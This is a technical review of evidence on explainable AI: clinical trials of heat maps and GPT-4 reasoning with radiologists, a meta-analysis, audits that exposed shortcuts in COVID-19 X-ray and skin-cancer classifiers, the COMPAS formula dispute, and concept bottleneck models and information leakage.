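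The heat maps probably helped because a radiologist can look at the marked spot on the lung and judge whether it shows a lesion. The factory task fits this explanation, since a defect also has a location on the product. A fraud analyst who learns that the delivery address raised an order's score has no similarly direct check, because an address does not look fraudulent the way a lesion looks abnormal. Both experiments used tasks with a specific spot to check, so they cannot show whether heat maps would help less without one.

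### Written reasoning for radiologists

An explanation in words can give a doctor more to check than a highlighted area. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, writing the diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model:

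- a diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification;
- step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, the radiologists' gain over the group without AI, and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, "following" means giving its first diagnosis. The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, which Spitzer and colleagues judged separately from its diagnosis.

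| Output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first), 80% (any) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. The radiologists who saw this reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), and this is the comparison that matters for judging the value of an explanation. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

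Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. The quality of the reasoning also made little difference. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time when it was not.

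Part of the advantage probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering changes its answers as well as adding an explanation, and here it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. A regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning over the diagnosis alone. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect of reasoning when they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. On those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. They point out that this check discards the cases where the outputs made the most difference.

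The list of five seems to have done real harm when its first entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options gives an illusion of completeness and discourages doctors from thinking of others. The list resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors learn to write themselves, so a familiar format does not by itself make an explanation safe. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, including those it assisted.

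### The average effect across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 papers. Each experiment measured how often people made the right choice in a classification task. One analysis, with 4,589 participants, compared giving people predictions with explanations to giving them no help. The other, with 7,706 participants, compared giving people predictions with explanations to giving them predictions alone.

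Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The average effect of explained predictions was 0.52 compared with no help and 0.09 compared with predictions alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained predictions would outscore a random person without help about 64% of the time, and a random person with predictions alone about 53% of the time.

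Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, using a standard checklist for randomised trials that covers matters such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The average effects were:

| Risk of bias | Explained predictions against no help | Explained predictions against predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
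| High | – | 0.28 |

Better studies therefore show a smaller benefit from explanations, but not a smaller benefit from AI assistance as a whole. The effect of 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias was not significantly different from zero. Without the studies with a high risk of bias, the overall effect of explanations fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Haag concludes that the true contribution of explanations is probably smaller than the overall average.

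This average provides little direct evidence about professionals, because most of the experiments gave ordinary participants tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying poisonous mushrooms or guessing whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 27 papers include none of the trials with fraud analysts or radiologists described above. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one can affect the next, but researchers often have to study small groups of specialists that way.

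Real benefits and harms can also average out to near zero. Haag found moderate variation between experiments, most of it due to five unusual results. The type of explanation did not account for this variation. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that showed similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with no significant difference between them. Haag suggests that the effect depends on whether an explanation suits the mental work the task requires. The contrast between finding a lesion and judging an order fits this suggestion, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

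*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, differs somewhat from Haag's analysis in its view of explanation types. In several of the studies, explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and their performance. Attributions more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear, as with the fraud analysts. The review describes patterns across studies and does not calculate an average effect, so it cannot show that one type works better than another. Haag's analysis did not cover concept-based explanations as a separate type, which may partly explain the difference.

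The underlying evidence is also weak. Ud Din and colleagues call it "methodologically fragile". They rejected 90 papers at the full-text stage because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, because one person's habits can dominate the result. The fraud trial, however realistic its task, had only three analysts and would also be at high risk by that standard.

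### Good decisions and faithful explanations

None of these trials shows whether the explanations were faithful. A map from a separate lesion detector might have helped the radiologists just as much, even though it would not have described the model. Spitzer and colleagues note that other research has found language models' explanations to be unfaithful. A radiologist could still benefit from the medical facts in an explanation whose reasoning did not produce the diagnosis.

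An explanation that doesn't help users can also still be faithful to the model. The fraud analysts did no better with TreeSHAP than with random features, but TreeSHAP may have described the model accurately without giving experienced analysts anything they could use. Haag could not examine whether valid explanations help more than invalid ones, because most of the experiments did not report the necessary information or were too similar in this respect.

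Placebo explanations can at least show whether an explanation's content matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a trial in which clinicians chose an insulin dose unaided, then with a model's suggested dose, and then with an explanation as well. For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation so that each contribution was assigned to the wrong feature. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible patient.

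That check makes the placebo clearly wrong but also medically implausible. A doctor who decides worse with the shuffled version, or trusts it less, may be reacting to the implausible medicine rather than to how poorly it describes the model. To separate the two, a trial would also need explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, like the ones Han and colleagues drew by hand for models that did not exist.

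## Faults in real models that explanations revealed or hid

The professionals in those trials used explanations to decide individual cases. Developers and auditors use them to find faults in a model, and an explanation that does not help a fraud analyst may still help with that. Experimenters had planted the faults in the controlled tests, but not in the models below, which predicted pneumonia deaths, COVID-19, skin cancer and reoffending. Anyone who suspected a fault in one of these models therefore needed other evidence that it was real.

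### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

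Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well enough that they died at a lower rate than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

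The project chose logistic regression over the networks. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers also knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar faults remained. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home.

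Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a more flexible interpretable model:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $y$ records whether the patient died, and $g$ converts the probability of death to a scale on which the terms add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model had 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 terms. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment also explained the last two effects.

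People saw the pattern in models they could read and inferred that the networks had learned it too. No post-hoc explanation played a part. The 2015 paper presents the inference as certain, while Caruana (2017) says only that the networks "probably did" learn the pattern.

The readable models already showed exactly how they used asthma, so a more faithful explanation would not have exposed the fault by itself. Doctors recognised it because they expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. Whether it is a fault depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the same model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

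Rules, logistic regression and the later model all linked asthma to lower risk, so the pattern was not specific to one method. There is less evidence that intensive care explains the pattern, and the 46 features cannot confirm it because none records what treatment a patient received. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts, but does not show, that adding treatment to the data and retraining would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk.

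The discovery also depended on the result being surprising. If good treatment had only halved the apparent danger of asthma, the asthma term would still have raised the predicted risk, as doctors expect, and they would have had little reason to question it.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. To reproduce this, they combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. A network trained on these images could predict the diagnosis from any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters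 that mark a patient's left or right side.

They trained networks on this dataset and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, then swapped the two datasets. Both times, the AUROC was above 0.99 on new images from the training sources. On images from the other dataset, it fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Simpler models showed the same drop. The original networks also showed it when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely cause.

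The drop showed that there was a fault but not what it was. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers reliably switched their diagnosis when given the altered images.

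That result still left open which of the changes mattered, so DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand:

- They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more.
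- They moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. The odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to such features but not how often they did. The researchers needed medical knowledge to recognise that a side marker or the position of the shoulders has no bearing on infection. Knowing how other teams had assembled their data was at least as useful, because it gave the researchers reason to suspect shortcuts before they saw any maps.

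Testing a network at other hospitals can fail to reveal a shortcut that also works there. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women test positive everywhere, a network can gain accuracy by using sex as a cue, without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn against relying on external tests alone.

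Some of the original developers had published saliency maps without finding these faults. DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that several teams showed only one to three maps each. A network that uses both lungs and side markers will produce some maps that highlight the lungs, so a few examples can easily give false reassurance.

Even a large number of maps would not show every shortcut, because maps mark places in an image and some shortcuts have no particular location. Sharpness is one example, like the sepia tone that LIME's patches could not express. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to detect particular shortcuts, and found that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets that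 medical professionals had curated.

The audit examined reconstructions of published models. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers tend to publish instructions instead of trained models, so his team built hundreds of its own. The audit is therefore stronger evidence about a way of collecting data than about any one team's model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

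### Skin-lesion classifiers and dermatologists' descriptions

Dermatologists judge a mole by its colours, texture and pigment patterns, which often occur in the same spot. In *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, Su-In Lee says saliency maps are poorly suited to such features.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, therefore used generated counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. The audit had four steps:

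1. For each classifier, train a generative model to alter photographs so that the classifier's output changes, while leaving alone anything that does not affect the output.
2. Make two realistic versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rates as benign and one that it rates as malignant.
3. Show the pairs in random order to two dermatologists, without revealing the classifier's ratings. Ask them which version looks more like melanoma and what differs between the two.
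4. Count how often each difference occurs and whether it goes with the benign or the malignant version.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference between the paired images for every classifier. The classifiers usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. But the pairs also differed in the background skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. One classifier also responded to darker images and cooler colours, which may reflect only the lighting or the camera.

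DeGrave and colleagues checked one of these findings independently by shifting the colour of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. A pinker tint made the classifier DeepDerm give more benign ratings and the app Scanoma give more malignant ones, which matched the pattern in the pairs. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. They could not check most of the other features this way because no existing technique could reliably change only one feature, such as a mole's pigment network.

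The dermatologists described how the pictures differed, which gave the researchers hypotheses they could sometimes test. The dermatologists could not always tell whether a feature was a shortcut. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, for instance, are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they may indicate sun exposure, which is a risk factor. Darker background skin was often associated with malignant ratings, but the researchers could not tell from the images whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, lighting or both. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss patterns that people cannot notice or describe.

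Agreement with the dermatologists was again a poor guide to accuracy. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed most closely with them about which image in a pair looked malignant, but others predicted melanoma better. None of the five performed satisfactorily on the only test collection known to be separate from all of their training data.

### What the COMPAS score depends on

COMPAS is a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, used throughout the US criminal justice system. Its maker, Northpointe, computes it from 137 questionnaire variables and keeps the formula secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a regression to scores from Broward County, Florida. They found a large coefficient for race after allowing for age, criminal history and sex, and concluded that being African American led to a higher score. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*,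 Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reproduced the coefficient but rejected the conclusion.

A formula can predict every score in the data perfectly and still attribute the scores to the wrong factor. Suppose a secret score depends only on age and is 8 at age 20, 2 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. In the available data, everyone in group A is 20, and everyone in group B is 40 or 60. An analyst fits a formula with a straight-line effect of age and an effect of group. The best fit is "2, plus 6 for members of group A", with no effect of age. The analyst could discover the mistake by scoring a 20-year-old from group B, but there is none in the data, and outsiders cannot calculate the secret score for a new person.

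Rudin and colleagues argue that something similar happened with COMPAS, since Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger. Northpointe's documentation describes a straight-line effect of age. If that description were right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because the people with those scores should have no other risk factors. Instead, they fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that. If Rudin and colleagues are right, Northpointe's own description of COMPAS was also misleading.

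They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race barely improved the predictions. With the best of their four methods, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once one accounts for age and criminal history.

This conclusion is uncertain as well. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use, and criminal history explained little of the remainder. One missing item is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, so the score may rely on people's economic circumstances. The score could also use stand-ins for race even if adding race yields only a small gain, because other correlated features can supply much of the same information. Rudin and colleagues say that nobody can verify their hypotheses without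 the formula. They also mention that Fisher and co-authors looked at all the models that approximate COMPAS well and found the ones that depend most and least on race. Reporting such a range is more honest than reporting one model's coefficient.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", but Rudin co-wrote both this paper and one of the three replies it cites, so this is hardly an independent verdict. ProPublica also reported that the score's error rates differed by race, a finding that does not depend on reconstructing the formula. Rudin and colleagues object that the comparison ignores age and criminal history, and that a model using age alone would be just as unfair by that standard. This part of the dispute is about what counts as fair rather than which factors the score uses.

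Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was refused parole and only later noticed an error on his COMPAS form. Because the model was secret, he could not show that the error had affected his score. They favour interpretable models for this reason.

### How many faults remain unseen

Post-hoc methods helped find real faults in the X-ray and skin-lesion models. In both cases, someone with medical training turned the explanation into a definite claim, and the researchers tested part of it by editing images and rerunning the models. Outsiders could form hypotheses about COMPAS but could not test them this way, and the dispute continued.

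Researchers found other faults without saliency maps or generated images. An auditor who suspects a fault can often test for it directly. DeGrave reports that researchers discovered that networks relied on chest drains by comparing results for different groups of patients. Others photographed skin lesions before and after marking them with surgical ink, and found that a skin-cancer system approved in Europe responded to the ink.

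According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered faults in accurate models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanation methods to find widespread shortcuts in models trained without labels, and warns that one such model could pass its faults on to many diagnostic tools adapted from it.

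A list of discovered faults cannot provide a detection rate, because auditors who find three faults in a model may have found all of them or only three of thirty. Researchers also have more reason to publish an audit that finds a fault than one that finds nothing, and an audit that finds nothing may have missed something. Published cases probably over-represent faults that are easy to see and name, such as reliance on a letter in the corner of an X-ray, because people have no reason to investigate a fault that looks like good medicine.

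## Explanations built on medical knowledge

In the audit of skin-cancer classifiers, dermatologists looked at altered photographs and tried to describe what the classifiers were responding to. Developers can avoid this step by building a model that names clinical signs before it gives a diagnosis. A doctor then reads "bone spur" or "grey patterns" instead of guessing what a bright patch on a heat map means. But the model's diagnosis may not actually depend on the signs it names, and experts often have to label thousands of images before a model can learn to name them.

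### From image to signs to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. The model has two parts and works in three steps:

1. The first part looks at the image and gives a score to each sign on a list that experts have drawn up.
2. The second part computes the diagnosis from those scores alone, without access to the image.
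3. A doctor who disagrees with a score can replace it, and the second part computes the diagnosis again.

Suppose a model looks for three signs of melanoma, scores each from 0 to 1, and diagnoses melanoma if the total is above 1.5. In one photograph it finds black dots at the edge of the lesion, but the dermatologist sees that they are specks of dirt and sets that score to 0:

| | Grey patterns | Black dots at the edge | White lines | Total | Diagnosis |
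|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Melanoma |
| After the correction | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Mole |

The correction works because the diagnosis depends only on the three scores. Koh and colleagues point out that it would not work in a network that predicts the signs and the diagnosis side by side, because changing a sign there does not change the diagnosis. The correction shows only how the model behaves. If severe arthritis usually comes with swelling, entering the correct value for swelling can improve a model's grading of arthritis even though swelling does not cause the disease.

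Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten signs that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, and a standard network had 0.44. On the birds, the bottleneck models misidentified 20% to 24% of the photographs and the standard network 17.5%. When the researchers simulated an expert correcting some of the models' wrong scores for the signs and attributes, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

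A post-hoc method can't recover concepts that a network never learned. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an attempt to read bird attributes out of a standard network after training, as a post-hoc method would. The error was 9.3%, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

Developers can train the two parts separately, with the second part learning from the experts' labels. They can also train the first part and then fit the second to its scores, or train both together, which lets the model adjust how it scores each sign to improve the diagnosis. Joint training gave the best result among the bottleneck models on the bird data, but these adjustments can also change what a sign's score means.

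### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose half of all lesions with grey patterns are melanomas, and a clinic places a ruler beside the melanomas when it photographs them. The model scores grey patterns at 0.9 when there is a ruler in the picture and 0.8 when there is not. Both scores correctly indicate that grey patterns are present. But the second part of the model learns to diagnose melanoma when the score is above 0.85, so it is responding to the ruler.

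A doctor reads the explanation "melanoma, because of grey patterns". The lesion does have grey patterns, and they are a recognised sign of melanoma, so the doctor sees nothing wrong. Corrections can also do harm. If a doctor agrees that a harmless mole has grey patterns and sets the score for grey patterns to 1, the diagnosis changes from mole to melanoma.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage in models whose first part was trained before anyone had chosen a diagnostic task, even when the concepts were irrelevant to that task. Leakage can therefore occur without a ruler or joint training. Each concept score reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so several scores together show roughly where it lies among the other cases. Adding more random concepts increased the leakage.

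In one demonstration, a model scores a handwritten digit only on whether it is a 4 and whether it is a 5, then uses those two scores to classify the digit as odd or even. Yes-or-no scores would be enough only for 4s and 5s. But a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and small differences like this in the scores help the model classify the other digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that reducing an image to a few scores still preserves some of the structure of the data.

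*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Margeloiu and co-authors, used the same two collections of knee X-rays and bird images. It found that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it, according to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). The evidence came from saliency maps, which have their own faults, but the bird labels make the finding plausible. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A crow with its wings hidden was still labelled as having black wings, so a model could predict this label correctly by recognising the crow and inferring its wing colour.

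### Measuring and limiting leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the diagnosis that the scores add to plain yes-or-no answers:

$$I_{\text{leakage}}=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $y$ is the diagnosis, $c$ the yes-or-no answers and $\hat c$ the scores. $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the ruler example, knowing that grey patterns are present leaves the diagnosis as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact score removes all uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. With real models, researchers can only estimate the leakage.

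*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes another measure based on information theory, and warns that a leaky score cannot be read as the probability that the concept is present. Even a low value on the tree-based measure would not prove that a model recognises grey patterns by looking at them. If the model used the ruler to decide whether grey patterns were present, its yes-or-no answers would already contain the shortcut.

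The simplest remedy is to round the scores before they reach the second part. In the ruler example, 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the hidden signal. The model's accuracy on these lesions then falls to 50%, because grey patterns alone do not separate the melanomas from the moles. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc solution. It also cites a critique of models that represent each concept by a list of numbers rather than a single score, since the extra numbers allow more leakage.

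Other remedies have worked less well. "Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models" explains why three of them do not fully prevent leakage: training the first part of the model before the second, adding unnamed scores to absorb the remaining information, and removing correlations between concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must get that information another way. Models trained to limit leakage lose more accuracy than other models when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes training a model to be accurate when an expert has set every concept to its true value, and calls leakage benign if it is compatible with that accuracy.

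That training would address the harmful correction in the ruler example, but it would not make the explanation faithful when nobody intervenes, because the model could still use the ruler. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. An incomplete list cannot fully explain the disease, but it can fully explain the predictions of a model that uses nothing else. A model that only counts yes-or-no signs may diagnose badly, but those signs still account for every diagnosis it makes.

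A hospital that accepts some leakage to gain accuracy can look for the affected cases by running the second part twice, once with the scores and once with the rounded answers. If the diagnosis changes, the named signs do not account for it, and the doctor should know that.

### Learned examples and textbook knowledge

IAIA-BL, which Barnett and co-authors presented in 2021, explains its readings of mammograms by comparing parts of a breast mass with examples learned from earlier images, such as a typical spiky edge. It uses the similarities to classify the edge of the mass, and from that it estimates the risk of cancer. A radiologist can see the matching example next to the new image. Radiologists marked the relevant areas in some of the training images, and the developers trained the model with a penalty for matches outside those areas.

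The model is designed to show how it calculates risk from similarity scores, but the scores themselves come from inside a neural network. It may match two patches because both are blurred, while the radiologist assumes that they match because both have spikes. The radiologists' marks restrict which parts of the image the model uses, but not which features it responds to there. Identifying those features would require a separate test, such as sharpening a patch and checking whether its similarity score changes.

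KnoBo, from Yang and co-authors in 2024, is closer to a concept bottleneck model but takes its concepts from medical literature. A language model reads textbooks or research articles and drafts questions about an image, such as whether a lesion has an irregular border. Classifiers answer the questions, and a weighted sum of the answers gives the diagnosis. Language models also help produce the training labels, so the design needs much less work from doctors.

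Yang and co-authors tested KnoBo on chest X-rays and skin photographs in which a misleading cue, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, was associated with the disease in the training data but with its absence in the test data. KnoBo performed much better than ordinary networks on these tests. This is indirect evidence about faithfulness, since a model whose scores also encoded the hospital's identity should have failed too, but it covers only the cues that the researchers reversed.

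### Two trials with dermatologists

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for characteristics on a list approved by dermatologists. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics, and it shows the doctor the name of each one and an outline of where it was found. The link from characteristics to diagnosis is faithful by design, because the last step only counts detections and so cannot use small differences between scores.

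To test the link from image to signs, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the areas that GradCAM marked as important and measured how much the system's output changed. They concluded that the explanations were faithful, but such tests have a familiar weakness: scrambled patches are unlike anything in the training data, which could itself change the output. They also found that the system's maps concentrated on the lesion far more than those of a standard network. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had trained the system to make its maps match the dermatologists' outlines.

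Fourteen dermatologists marked characteristics and areas in 3,611 images. One of them labelled every image, and the others did 200 to 300 lesions each. They knew the biopsy result and had to justify it, so some may have recorded a sign because it fit the diagnosis. One annotator justified most of the mole diagnoses with "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. This label is closer to a conclusion than to a visible sign. It became the system's most common explanation for a mole, and many doctors in the trial disagreed with it.

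Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, ran a second trial with a revised system and tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The accuracy figures below are balanced, meaning that they average the share of melanomas and the share of moles classified correctly:

| | 2024 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
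| Accuracy without AI | 66.2% | – |
| With the system's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| With diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| p-value for adding the explanation | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| Accuracy of the system alone | 81% | 86.5% |

In the 2024 trial, the explanations raised doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but did not significantly improve accuracy. Doctors also followed the system more often when it was wrong (67.9% of the time, up from 63.0%), though this difference was not significant.

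Before seeing any AI output, the doctors recorded which characteristics they saw. When both they and the system diagnosed melanoma, the doctors' trust was somewhat higher if their list of characteristics overlapped more with the system's (a correlation of 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative. The melanoma result could reflect either confirmation bias or sensible trust.

The 2025 report suggests several reasons for the different results. The second system was more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the first showed every characteristic it had detected. Participants in the first trial also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, which may have distracted them.

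The results may differ less than "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points, and the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.1. The difference between the gains is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A small benefit of one to three points would fit both trials.

Part of that benefit could come from the order of the phases. In both trials, doctors judged the same images first with the diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the explanation. Any improvement from practice or from familiarity with the images would therefore look like an effect of the explanation. The 2025 report cites research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes familiarity a less likely cause but does not rule out practice with the task.

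The revision also changed how the explanation relates to the diagnosis. To learn from unannotated images, the 2025 system uses one network with separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics. As described, the diagnosis is no longer computed from the characteristics, so correcting a characteristic would leave the diagnosis unchanged. Koh and colleagues warned about this side-by-side design. The two outputs may often rely on the same features, but the design does not guarantee this and the 2025 report includes no test of it. There is therefore less reason to consider the explanations faithful in this trial than in the earlier one, although this trial showed the clearer benefit.

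Eye tracking showed that, with explanations on the screen, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 16.7 points when they agreed with the system and 22.7 when they disagreed. Spillner and colleagues similarly found that lay people spent less time on a decision when the AI agreed with them.

### Doing without most of the expert labels

In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) reduced the labelling work by using models that other teams had already trained. One model compares a photograph with written descriptions of skin signs to identify which are present. A language model then receives the list of signs as text and gives a diagnosis. A doctor can correct the list by editing the text.

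On three collections of skin images, the best combinations beat an ordinary concept bottleneck model by 1.5 to 8 percentage points. Replacing the predicted signs with the experts' labels improved the diagnoses further, so errors in recognising the signs still made the system's diagnoses worse.

In the basic version, the language model receives only yes-or-no signs, which leaves little room for leakage. But nobody can inspect how it weighs them, as they could with a weighted sum. Patrício and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the prompt, choosing training images that looked like the new photograph and giving their true diagnoses. If the most similar images were all melanomas, the model may output "melanoma" for that reason, whatever signs are listed. They simulated corrections to the signs but did not test how much the examples influenced the diagnosis.

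### Medical rules added to a post-hoc explanation

The insulin-dosing system mentioned among the clinical trials puts medical knowledge into the explanation and leaves the model alone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* starts from a neural network that recommends doses and a relative of SHAP that also gives contributions to pairs of features. A panel of three specialists reviewed the explanations and, with the engineers, turned their objections into rules. The software then looks for contributions $\alpha$ that minimise

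$$\text{misfit to the model}(\alpha)+\sum_k \lambda_k\,\text{Constraint}_k(\alpha)$$

where each constraint penalises a breach of one rule and $\lambda_k$ sets how heavily. This required far less expert time than labelling thousands of images.

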